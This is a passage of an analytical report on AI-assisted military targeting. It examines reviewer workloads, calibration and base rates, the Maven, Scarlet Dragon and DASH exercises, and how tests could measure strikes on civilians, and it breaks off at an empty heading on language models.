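Ten reviewers who each work a 12-hour shift have a total of 7,200 minutes a day. That allows 7.2 minutes per target if they have 1,000 targets to review, and 1.4 minutes if they have 5,000.

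Those two workloads match the reporter Katrina Manson's figures for Maven. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. These figures describe capacity and don't show that officers ever approved 5,000 targets in a day. Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target.

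These averages overstate the time available for each target, because they allow none for meals, handovers or difficult cases. They also assume that cues arrive at an even rate. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, point out that software could process a satellite's sweep of an enemy base in seconds and produce up to thousands of possible targets at once. Even a burst of 200 would give each of the ten reviewers 20 cases, and at 7.2 minutes per case the last would wait more than two hours. To keep 7.2 minutes per target at 5,000 targets, a headquarters needs 50 reviewers.

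Suppose it keeps ten reviewers, and that they go from careful to hurried as a result. With the same mix of cues as in the town, 1,000 cues a day lead to about 51 false approvals, and 5,000 cues lead to about 1,284. Five times the workload produces about 25 times as many mistakes, because there are five times as many false cues and each is five times as likely to be approved. This result depends heavily on how far review is assumed to deteriorate, and only experiments on people can show whether that assumption is realistic.

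### When speed prevents mistakes

The calculation so far treats delay as harmless, which is unfair to the supporters of faster targeting, since targets move.

Suppose that 10 per cent of the correctly identified targets move away during each hour between identification and strike. A slow process with careful review takes three hours, and a fast one takes half an hour.

| Process | Wrong when approved | Right when approved, gone by the time of the strike | Total wrong |
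|---|---|---|---|
| Three hours, careful review | 10.5% | 24.3% | 34.8% |
| Half an hour, careful review | 10.5% | 4.6% | 15.1% |
| Half an hour, hurried review | 37.0% | 3.2% | 40.2% |

Speed cuts the share of wrong strikes by more than half if the time is saved in gathering data and passing messages, but if it is saved by shortening review, the fast process does worse than the slow one. The table probably overstates the benefit of speed a little, because it counts every strike on an abandoned position as wrong, although some would only hit an empty field. The figures are also for targets that move. A building stays where it is, so spending an extra day checking who uses it reduces accuracy far less, though commanders may have other reasons for haste.

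### Second checks on the same record

A natural way to reduce wrong approvals is to add a second reviewer. If that person is as careful as the first and makes mistakes independently, false approvals in the town fall from 4.75 to about 0.5, and the share of approvals that are wrong falls from about 10 per cent to just over 1 per cent.

But suppose that four of the 4.75 are places like the repair workshop, where the file still lists an ammunition store. The second reviewer reads the same entry and approves all four. He or she rejects almost all of the remaining 0.75, but also a tenth of the real targets, so 4.1 of about 40.5 approvals, or 10 per cent, are still wrong. The headquarters has doubled its reviewing staff and gained almost nothing, because multiplying the odds a second time is valid only when the second check errs independently of the first.

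Wolf distinguishes two kinds of human check. A reviewer can look over the data the software used and ask whether the result seems plausible, or can check a feature the software has not used. The second kind is more promising for the workshop, but only if the new feature bears on the likely mistake. Who goes in and out would be a useful one. In disputed press accounts of Lavender, the operator checked only whether the person was male. If four-fifths of the people a system wrongly flagged were men, that check would catch only a fifth of the errors.

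Software can run some checks too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool that searches within a chosen distance of a proposed target for entries in the no-strike list and any other data the commander selects. Its developer says commanders can run several such checks during targeting. This is a good use of software because it can repeat searches without fatigue, but repeating a search of the no-strike list won't reveal a school that the list omits.

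The same error can also affect many targets. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026), a law professor warns that AI allows bad data to produce bad results at unprecedented speed and scale. Part of the danger is that a faster force makes more strikes before it can learn from its first mistake. If it takes two days to discover that a strike hit civilians because of a faulty data source, a force that strikes ten targets a day will have made 20 more strikes by then, and one that strikes 300 a day will have made 600. According to a think-tank estimate in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), 300 strikes a day is the lower end of the pace at which the US campaign against Iran settled after three weeks.

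### More checking or more targets

A force can reduce its error rate and still make more errors if it strikes more often. If 1 per cent of 30 strikes a day are wrong, it hits the wrong target 0.3 times a day, or about once every three days. If it increases to 1,000 strikes a day and halves its error rate to 0.5 per cent, it hits the wrong target five times a day, almost 17 times as often. To keep the number at 0.3, it would have to cut the rate to 0.03 per cent.

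Defenders of the faster force can fairly reply that the total number of mistakes may matter more than the daily count. If a war requires strikes on 10,000 targets regardless of speed, the slow force takes about 11 months and makes 100 mistakes, while the fast one takes ten days and makes 50. On that assumption, civilians are better off with the faster force. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether software brings forward strikes that would have happened anyway or adds new ones.

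Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, fears that AI adds mistakes. His illustrative figures contrast human analysts who find 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. That is 18,250 a year, so the error rate would have to fall by more than 99 per cent to keep the number of mistakes level. But he worries more about the strikes that are not mistakes. The law permits but does not require attacks on military objectives, and armed forces have often held back partly because they lacked the capacity to attack everything they lawfully could, a limit that software removes. He and the lawyer Yuval Shany have explored stricter rules for AI-assisted strikes, such as presuming a strike unlawful if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky concedes that nobody knows whether an army in a bitter urban war would destroy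 much less without the software.

Analysts could use the time that software saves to do much more checking. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes an interview in which Colonel Cukor of Project Maven said that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. In a ten-hour day, that is 582 minutes of collecting and 18 of analysis. If software cut the collecting time by nine-tenths, to 58 minutes, analysts could handle the same number of targets and spend 30 times as long analysing each. Or they could give each target the same brief analysis and handle almost eight times as many.

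Commanders can also double the analysis time for every target and still handle more than six times as many as before. A commander who refuses even that is giving up a lot of checking for a fairly small gain in output. The CSIS explainer claims that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. The arithmetic shows that this is possible, but only if someone reserves the time for analysis, and commanders under pressure to show results have reasons not to. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early American use of AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

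More nominations do not necessarily lead to more strikes. If a force has weapons for only 20 targets a day and uses a longer list to choose the 20 with the best evidence, faster cueing lowers both the number and the share of mistaken strikes.

### Letting confidence scores decide who checks

Lowrance and colleagues at the US Army War College want to avoid making people check every step for every target. They propose a controller, a small program that takes two inputs for each target: the software's confidence in its identification, and the commander's current tolerance for risk, set with something like a dial. Each input can be low, moderate or high, which gives nine rules. Human involvement is greatest when both inputs are low, and a person must then verify the output of each step. If both are high, software does everything up to the final authorisation, a decision that a person always makes.

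The controller uses fuzzy logic, which lets an input belong partly to two categories, so a tiny change in a score does not flip the result. In the paper's example, a tolerance of 33 out of 100 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 counts as half moderate and half high. Four rules then apply with equal weight, and the controller averages their results to pick one of three levels of oversight.

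Scoring cues is attractive because it lets reviewers spend their time on doubtful cases. Suppose 400 of the day's 1,000 cues score about 0.95 and need only a one-minute final look. The ten reviewers then have more than 11 minutes for each of the other 600, instead of 7.2 minutes for every cue.

This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match real accuracy. If they are, 20 of the 400 fast-tracked cues are wrong, but if the true accuracy is 75 per cent, 100 are wrong, and they reach the final officer with the least scrutiny. Lowrance and colleagues accept that classifiers make mistakes on unfamiliar images, but their controller estimates uncertainty mainly from the classifier's own score, so it has no good way to detect those mistakes.

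Base rates cause a further problem that better training images would not fix. Suppose a score of 0.9 correctly indicated a 90 per cent chance that an object was military in tests where half the objects were. In the town, where only 5 per cent are, the same evidence would give a probability of about 32 per cent under Bayes' rule. The developers would have to adjust the scores for each place, which would require knowing roughly what share of the objects there were military.

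In principle, the commander's dial expresses how much worse a wrong strike is than a missed target. If a wrong strike is 19 times as bad, a force should attack only when the probability that the target is military exceeds 95 per cent. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), a general study of how to divide work between software and reviewers, shows that the best cut-off is 50 per cent if the scores are calibrated and the aim is to be right as often as possible. That cut-off would be unacceptable for air strikes because it treats a wrong strike as no worse than a missed target.

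Lowrance and colleagues expect commanders to turn the dial down in crowded cities and up in open country, or when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops. The settings for cities and open country fit the arithmetic, because open country usually has a higher base rate. Turning the dial up for troops in danger may not fit. If they are fighting in a town, their tolerance for risk is high but the base rate is low, so the controller would relax the checks where false cues are most common.

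An army could guard against bad calibration by checking a random sample of high-scoring cues against independent evidence. If the cues scored 0.95, a sample of 40 should contain about two errors, and ten would be a clear warning. The War College paper suggests a related precaution, in which analysts search some of the raw imagery without cues to find what the software missed. The paper reports no experiment with the controller but lists one as future work.

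### What the arithmetic leaves out

These calculations count every wrong strike equally, whether it hits an empty lorry or a full school. They also leave out civilians who die near a correctly identified target. Crootof cites research on more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan, so perfect identification would not have prevented the other half.

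Missed targets can also lead to deaths. In the town, the software overlooks five military objects and the careful reviewer rejects 4.5 more. Any rocket launchers among them may later be used against soldiers or civilians.

The base rate is the least certain input. Nobody in a war knows how many of the 1,000 objects are military, and the enemy tries to hide the number. Decoys can raise the number of false cues, and fighters who move into civilian buildings make military and civilian objects harder to tell apart. As a result, even careful measurements of the software from last month may no longer be accurate.

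Finally, the model holds reviewers' behaviour fixed, but real reviewers respond to the machine they work with. Suppose developers cut the false-alarm rate in the town from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, so that only 4.75 of about 50 cues are false. If the reviewer, who now sees nine correct cues out of ten, stops looking closely and approves everything, the town ends up with 4.75 false approvals, the same number as before the improvement.

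## Exercises that timed people with and without machine help

Most published figures on how much time AI saves in targeting come from two series of American exercises. In Scarlet Dragon, an Army headquarters practises finding and striking targets with the Maven Smart System. In the Air Force's DASH series, crews and software work on timed planning problems. Both have produced large gains in speed, but the published accounts contain much less about mistakes.

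### Scarlet Dragon and the inflatable tank

The XVIII Airborne Corps, which the Army sends to crises at short notice, began Scarlet Dragon in 2020 as a table-top exercise in a basement, according to the U.S. Army's *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters*. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the current exercise, in which soldiers find possible targets, identify and locate them, narrow the list to the lawful ones, set priorities, assign each target to a unit and fire. They begin with basic simulations and finish with live rounds against practice targets. Company engineers work beside them, and the developers revise the software in 90-day cycles.

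The corps' first trial of Maven, in August 2020, went poorly, and one soldier's early verdict was that AI didn't work for artillery. The first Scarlet Dragon exercise with a live target followed in December. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that soldiers and Marines used commercial satellite imagery and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank standing in the open on a North Carolina base. The system passed the data to a Marine missile system, which struck the tank. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, said in a speech reported by MeriTalk (2024) that this first "digital target pass" took 743 minutes, more than 12 hours. By August 2024 the corps could complete one in under a minute.

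These figures compare a prototype with its own later version, so they don't show how long the corps would have taken in 2020 with radios and experienced staff, who might well have taken less than 743 minutes. Still, passing messages faster doesn't reduce the time for review. If a tenth of the remaining mobile targets leave every hour, as in the earlier calculation, 73 per cent would be gone after 743 minutes and almost none after one minute.

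### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure from Scarlet Dragon is the roughly 20 people in the corps's targeting cell. Probasco reported that with this staff the corps had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff to handle urgent targets. Many people consider the 2003 cell the most efficient in US military history.

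Probasco's team at CSET interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The corps also shared data from Maven. But the study was meant to explain how the corps and its contractors built the software, not to test it. It gives no source for the comparison and does not define the "performance" that the corps matched, which could mean, for example, targets per day or minutes per target.

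The settings were also very different. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, across a large country, against an enemy who hid among civilians. The corps fired at practice targets on training grounds, where the organisers knew what each target was and nobody lived nearby. A cell working for a few days on a range does not face the disputed reports, outdated files and exhaustion that a wartime staff does.

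The headcounts may not be comparable either. The 20 are the people in the corps' cell, while the 2,000 are the staff who supported the cell in Iraq. The corps had support too. Probasco confirmed that at least 21 companies helped build the system, and her team saw several of their engineers helping soldiers use it. The corps' cell also had two decades of other improvements, such as direct access to satellite imagery. AI therefore can't account for the whole hundredfold reduction.

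The claim has become firmer with repetition. In 2026 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, citing only the 2024 study, dated the result to 2022 and wrote that 20 people had done targeting work that once required 2,000. They also described the corps' work as deliberate targeting, although the original comparison was with a cell for urgent targets. They used "20 do the work of 2,000" as a benchmark for what AI might achieve in ammunition supply and air planning.

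The true saving is probably large even if it is well short of a hundredfold, because a shared system removes much of the manual work. But some of those 2,000 people presumably checked targets, and the comparison doesn't show who does that checking now. Army leaders hope that firing units with Maven will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If 20 people split those decisions equally, with one person per target, each would have 72 seconds per target.

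### DASH-2: ten plans in eight seconds

The Air Force's DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) series is closer to an experiment because it has a comparison group. In DASH-2, held in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build software that chooses the best available weapon system to destroy an already identified target. The developers first watched crews do the job without machine help. In the final demonstrations, crews with the software competed against crews without it, and the organisers measured speed, quantity and quality, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025).

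Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported the most quoted result, from Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the series. Staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The outlet calculated that the software was 400 times as fast, a figure that compares the time per plan. The software finished its full set of plans 120 times as fast as staff finished theirs.

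Neither ratio includes the time a person needs to check the machine's plans. The last row of the table adds a hypothetical minute to check each plan.

| What the clock covers | Staff (3 plans) | Software (10 plans) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per plan | 5 min 20 s | 0.8 s | 400 times |
| Time until all the plans are ready | 16 min | 8 s | 120 times |
| The same, with one minute to check each machine plan | 16 min | 10 min 8 s | 1.6 times |

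The checking time almost eliminates the software's speed advantage, although the commander also gets seven more plans. A commander who checked only the software's top three would finish in just over three minutes, about five times as fast as the staff. The time saved therefore depends much more on how many plans people check, and how carefully, than on whether the software takes 8 or 80 seconds.

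Official figures for the same exercise also vary. The Department of War reported a time of less than ten seconds and 30 times as many options as human-only teams produced. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team that runs the series, described recommendations as "16-fold faster" (Collins, 2026, *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*). Ohlund may have been averaging over several tools or timing a different part of the task.

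Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours for a single problem. The tools ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent. Since officers would not review every option, the quality of the ranking matters far more than the number of options, but the published figures cover only the number.

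### Whether the plans worked

The accounts of DASH-2 are harder to reconcile on quality than on speed. The Department of War described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance", but Claude told reporters that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example of a plan that picks a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

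Both statements could be true, because "on par" only compares the software's plans with the human ones, and we don't know how good those were. If 70 per cent of the staff's plans and 70 per cent of the software's were sound, their accuracy would be equal, but three of the software's ten plans would still fail. The Department of War does mention 70 per cent validity for one algorithm. It adds that a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90 per cent, which sounds like a forecast rather than the result of a second test.

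Breaking Defense noted that subtle errors like these are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct. Anyone would reject a plan to send tanks on an air mission, but to reject the infrared weapon, an officer has to know how it finds its target and check the weather. Claude blamed the errors on the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks, and he expected developers to reduce the errors. That improvement is plausible for known factors such as cloud, which programmers can add to the software once someone notices they are missing.

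### DASH-3: the best tool and the average crew

DASH-3 tested longer plans in September 2025. American, Canadian and British personnel had to plan an airstrike, reroute aircraft from a damaged base, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a drifting Navy ship. In the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that software generated plans in under a minute, while people took around 19 minutes. The best software's plans were "viable and tactically valid" 97 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people's plans.

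This is the most impressive result in either series, since the software was both faster and better. Colonel Ohlund also said the machine's recommendations were "up to 90%" faster. If he meant they took 90% less time, that would reduce 19 minutes to 1.9, not to under one, so the figures probably come from different tools or problems.

The 97 per cent is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent seems to cover all the human plans. Choosing the best tool after the test inflates its score. Suppose that 80 per cent of the plans from each of seven tools are valid, and that judges score 20 plans from each. There is a 39 per cent chance that at least one tool gets 19 or 20 right. Reporting only that tool's result would make a true score of 80 per cent look like 95 or better.

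Luck of this kind is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 97 and 48. But how much of the gap it explains is uncertain without the scores of the other tools, the score of the best human crew and the number of plans. A simple remedy would be to test the winning tool on new problems and report that score.

The Air Force's account also doesn't explain how judges decided whether a plan was valid. They may have followed a strict checklist or used their professional opinion, and they may have known which plans came from software. Requiring a plan to be consistent with every figure in the briefing papers would have favoured software, which can look up each one. A good score would mean more if the plan had to survive an enemy's response.

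Ohlund described other limits in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews normally use classified networks with real performance data, but here they used unclassified approximations. Both people and software received about 20 pages of background documents. The people often forgot or misremembered them under pressure, whereas Ohlund said the computer does not forget.

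The winning company's developers had put all the data into a standard form beforehand, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into something the software could use. The software's time of under a minute does not seem to include any of that work. Crews might also have done better with a tidy version of the briefing, so it would have been useful to test a third group that had the cleaned data but no AI.

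The design is defensible because staff in wartime do face unfamiliar problems and bad spreadsheets, and software that copes with both is valuable. The test probably gives a fair picture of how inexperienced planners perform in a crisis, but it is weaker evidence about an experienced team doing its usual job.

DASH-3 also did not show whether developers had fixed the kind of fault Claude described after DASH-2. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant outputs. He also said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating plans is only one of 13 steps towards an order that forces can carry out.

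The 97 per cent figure is for the software's recommendations, not the decisions of the people who used them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who began as a sceptic, said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. The published percentages don't show whether crews improved on such drafts, which could have made their results better than the software's alone, or accepted everything and passed on its errors.

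### Wrong targets and the people nearby

These results reveal little about danger to civilians. The task in DASH-2 began after someone had identified the target, so if the lorry carrying drainpipes had been one of the problems, it would have arrived labelled "rocket launcher". The software could have earned full marks for choosing the ideal weapon in eight seconds, even though the strike would have killed a civilian.

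Weapon choice affects civilians who live near a real target, since a smaller warhead may spare the house next door. Ohlund said the DASH-3 tools considered risk, fuel, time constraints, the mix of forces and routes. Risk might include risk to civilians, but he didn't say so. The Department of War's account of DASH-2 leaves out what kinds of targets the crews faced, so we can't tell from it whether any were in populated areas.

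The first DASH exercise tested the task closest to tipping and cueing. Edwards (2025), in *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment*, calls this task "perceived actionable entity", which suggests noticing something that may call for action. According to Breaking Defense, the Air Force claimed that AI made this work seven times as fast with no more mistakes than humans. Even if true, this claim doesn't show whether the number of mistakes stayed level or only the rate, and it doesn't distinguish overlooking a launcher from flagging a civilian lorry.

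The 2026 exercises have focused on combining the tools. *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a two-week event that tested software from earlier DASH rounds on problems spanning air, space, sea, land and cyberspace. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions and better teamwork between people and software. A later DASH put a Space Force officer in charge of a joint crew. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) presents this as evidence that such teams can significantly speed up attacks.

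Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* adds that the organisers collected workload data and ran competing companies' tools in a single government-owned test environment. That could make comparisons much fairer. But none of these accounts of the 2025 and 2026 exercises reports how often people or software misidentified a target.

The corps in Scarlet Dragon probably has some figures of this kind. Cogbill said that testers check the algorithms every 90 days against a baseline from 2020, and that a contractor tests them continuously. Soldiers also noticed when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, and operators sometimes switched algorithms off for that reason. It is encouraging that operators can catch a fault when they know the software well and have its developers in the room, though this doesn't show how many faults they missed.

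### Who checked the results

The people who ran these exercises also had a stake in them. The Air Force organised DASH, judged the plans and announced the scores through its own press office. CSET is independent of the Army, but it based its account of Scarlet Dragon on interviews with the people who built and used Maven, and on data the corps chose to share. Probasco also considered the system's details unsuitable for publication because US forces still use it.

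None of the sources discussed here reports an independent evaluation of the speed or accuracy figures from Scarlet Dragon or DASH. The Pentagon's inspector general reported on Project Maven's contract management in 2022 and on the cybersecurity of a related network in 2023, but neither report was about whether the software finds the right targets. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, concludes that many claims about how well military AI works "remain untested".

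Organisers could measure misidentification in an exercise by placing civilian lorries, decoys and sites with outdated files among the practice targets, then comparing how many civilian objects a crew with AI and a crew without it approved as targets. Both crews would need the same data and time limit, and judges would need to score the results without knowing which crew had used AI.

Such a test would have to be much larger than 20 problems. A crew that wrongly approves 5 per cent of civilian objects would still make no mistakes on 20 of them 36 per cent of the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, a crew would have to judge about 300 civilian objects and approve none. The corps runs Scarlet Dragon nearly every three months, so it could reach 300 in a year by including 75 in each exercise.

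## Tests of whether software can tell military from civilian

An exercise with civilian lorries and outdated sites hidden among the practice targets would test whether a person or program can recognise an object, work out what people use it for, and judge whether the law permits an attack on it. The few published accuracy figures measure recognition, the easiest of these tasks.

| Task | Question about the yard in the earlier example | What could answer it |
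|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Is there a flatbed lorry or a rocket launcher behind the wall? | A clear image |
| Use | Does the army still store ammunition in the shed? | Days of watching who comes and goes, a recent record, a call to someone nearby |
| Legal judgement | May a commander attack it now? | Its current use, the military advantage of destroying it, the expected harm to people around it |

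### What an image can show

Image recognition can tell a launcher from a flatbed lorry because they have different shapes. Testing this is simple in principle, since the developer can show the program new pictures of vehicles that somebody has inspected and count the mistakes.

Images often don't show how something is used, as with the yard. The same pickup may carry fighters one day and a family the next. Sometimes images do contain hints. A Tomahawk missile struck a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Military Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of older satellite images, in which a wall separating the building from a naval compound appears between 2013 and 2016. But a wall only suggests that something has changed, and an analyst would have learned far more from the school's website than from overhead images.

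Software that infers what a site is used for is also harder to test. The developer needs to know the right answers, and in wartime those usually come from intelligence files. If the file wrongly lists the repair workshop as an ammunition store, the test will score a program as correct for repeating the mistake.

Whether something is legally a military target depends on the circumstances at the time of the attack, so a picture of it can't be given a fixed legal label. Even so, Military Times reports that Maven uses Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. This may save lawyers some drafting time. But language models produce likely text without checking it against the world, as Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out, and they sometimes present false information with confidence.

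### The 60 per cent figure

The best-known accuracy figure for Maven is that it correctly identifies objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate falls below 30 per cent. Military Times repeated these numbers in the present tense in a March 2026 article about the war with Iran, but the tests were more than two years old. The numbers come from Pentagon data in a February 2024 Bloomberg report by Katrina Manson, when developers were revising Maven in 90-day cycles. If they kept to that schedule, Maven went through about eight more rounds of changes before the war.

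The figures therefore describe past performance, and they are fairly vague. Military Times doesn't report what the objects were, how many images the test used, or whether the people and the software had the same time to look. "Correctly identifies" is also ambiguous, like the error rate reported for Lavender. It could mean either that the software found 60 of every 100 military vehicles or that 60 of every 100 objects it flagged were labeled correctly. The second meaning would be much worse for civilians, because 40 of every 100 cues would be wrong.

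Software that does worse than people can still be useful to them. Suppose an analyst finds 84 of 100 vehicles and the software finds 60. If their misses are unrelated, the software catches about 10 of the 16 the analyst missed, and together they find about 94. If camouflage nets hide the same 16 vehicles from both, they still find only 84.

The comparison also assumes that an analyst is available. Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one person would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Without software, even mediocre software, nobody would look at most of those pictures. That is a good reason to use the software for searching, but a much weaker reason to rely on its label when somebody is about to approve a strike, because a person can look at the picture then.

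### Newer official results

No newer official accuracy figure for Maven appears to be public. The closest is a claim from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over the programme's computer-vision models in 2022. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among Maven's successes "improving the accuracy of our models to meet or exceed human" performance in detection, classification and tracking. This could mean the models have passed the human level or are moving towards it. If they have passed it, the 2024 comparison no longer holds, at least for the objects and conditions in the agency's tests.

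The agency has also begun to accredit imagery models against common criteria for accuracy, reliability and security, with a standard "model card" for each. MeriTalk reported in 2025 that two models had passed, one of them from Maven. This is an improvement on having no common standard, though outsiders would need the scores and test conditions to judge what a pass means. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, might also publish results, but its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no entry for Maven in its lists of department-wide and Army programmes. Testers may well have examined the software elsewhere or in secret.

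Officials seem more willing to talk about speed. The Cipher Brief quotes NGA's director as saying that the best measure of the year's progress is how quickly the agency runs its models on incoming images. He also said that humans are needed to train the machine and make sure it is right. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), an advocacy report from the Washington think tank SCSP, goes further and argues that the technology is mature and that slow institutions are now the problem. The technology may be mature for counting ships in a harbour on a clear day. Published test results could show whether it is also mature for telling a launcher from a flatbed truck under trees.

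### When the war looks different from the training data

A general explanation for the drop below 30 per cent in bad conditions is that a detector learns whatever separated the labelled examples, including accidental differences in how they were collected. If every launcher in the training pictures stood on sand, the program may learn to look for sand too, and give a launcher in a wet field a lower score. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on pictures of Houston would not necessarily do well in Russia or Germany, where the landscape is different. The paper adds that operators can sometimes, but not always, see the performance getting worse.

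A targeting program's confidence scores can be much higher than its accuracy. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 per cent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, told Defense One that the program was "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. An officer who trusted the scores would have expected one mistake in ten identifications and got seven or eight. Current models are probably much better.

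Camouflage is a deliberate version of the same problem. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. His figure is an estimate, not a measurement. He thinks the technique suits large offensives against uncamouflaged targets, and the newspaper notes that Iran's fixed military sites may fit that description. Fixed sites are easier to see, but they are also where outdated records do the most damage, so good performance on them is less reassuring.

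Bad weather and camouflage mainly make software miss military targets. When people change their habits, it may also flag civilians by mistake. If fighters switch from army trucks to white vans and developers retrain the software to look for white vans, bakers and plumbers who drive them could be flagged too. Civilians also change their behaviour. A column of cars driving at night without lights would be suspicious in peacetime, but during an evacuation it would be families fleeing.

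Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* raises the concern that targeting software may rely on patterns from earlier wars. According to the article, Maven's designers built it to deal with car bombs, and in Afghanistan such systems searched surveillance video for activity that resembled past attacks. A person loading heavy containers into a car would fit that pattern even if the containers held water. The article describes strikes on civilians who had just loaded water into cars in Kabul in 2021 and in Lebanon in 2023. It acknowledges that outsiders cannot know how the attackers chose those targets, so the two cases illustrate the concern but do not confirm it.

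Collecting more data would help with terrain and weather but would not remove all of the uncertainty. Probasco and colleagues compare the problem to tossing a coin, where a thousand tosses can show that the coin is fair but not how it will land next. Similarly, a long record of a van's journeys may show that it carries weapons one day in ten, but an officer still would not know whether it is carrying weapons this afternoon.

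### From contacts to suspicion

Some targeting software scores people by how closely their contacts and habits resemble those of known fighters, as Israel's Lavender reportedly did in Gaza. Such a system would tend to misjudge aid workers, because their ordinary working practices could raise their suspicion scores. According to Just Security's article, they often travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, hand out supplies from guarded compounds, use their radios and phones heavily, and talk regularly to armed groups to arrange not to be attacked.

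The errors can also spread. Suppose the program counts every flagged person as a suspicious contact when it scores others. If it wrongly flags an aid coordinator, the scores rise slightly for everyone the coordinator phones, including drivers and hospital staff who also phone one another. Some of them may then cross the threshold for being flagged without having done anything new. An analyst who checks one of these cases will find links to several flagged people, which look like corroboration but all result from the same mistake.

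It is hard to measure how often software mistakes civilians for fighters. Testers can inspect a tank to confirm what it is, but they can rarely confirm that a suspected fighter is one, so they score the software against an intelligence service's earlier judgments. A program that agreed with the service 95 per cent of the time would have learned to imitate it, but testers would still not know how often the service was right.

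### Testing for the red cross

Protected emblems are unusual because an image of one does contain a legally important fact. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark people and objects that the Geneva Conventions protect, and deliberately attacking them is a war crime. Just Security's 2026 article argues that military testing neglects these emblems. The Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers or other humanitarian actors, and no clear standard for measuring whether they do. The article also claims that emblems "appear to be absent from training sets" or are treated as background noise. That claim is an inference, since outsiders can't inspect the training data.

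The proposed remedy is a pass-or-fail test. Testers would show the software scenes containing protected emblems, and it would fail if it recommended a strike on them. Before using a system in a new region, commanders would also have to certify that it had been validated for the civilian conditions and aid organisations there. The International Committee of the Red Cross would help set standards for the training data.

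One objection is that fighters could paint red crosses on their lorries. The article accepts this risk and argues that an enemy's crime doesn't cancel the duty to protect civilians. In practice, the test would only stop the software from proposing the target, and an officer with evidence that fighters were misusing an ambulance could still raise the case by hand. A mistaken refusal would create some extra work, which seems minor compared with bombing a clinic.

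A good result on this test would address only part of the danger. On the sharpest commercial satellite images, where one pixel covers about 30 centimetres, a cross one metre wide is roughly three pixels across. It may not be visible at all through dust or on a thermal camera. Many aid groups use their own logos, and most civilians carry no emblem. If operators came to treat the absence of a red cross as a sign that a vehicle was a legitimate target, the test would have made things worse. The test is still cheap and specific, and a military that says its software helps protect civilians should have little trouble agreeing to it.

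### Language models that choose targets

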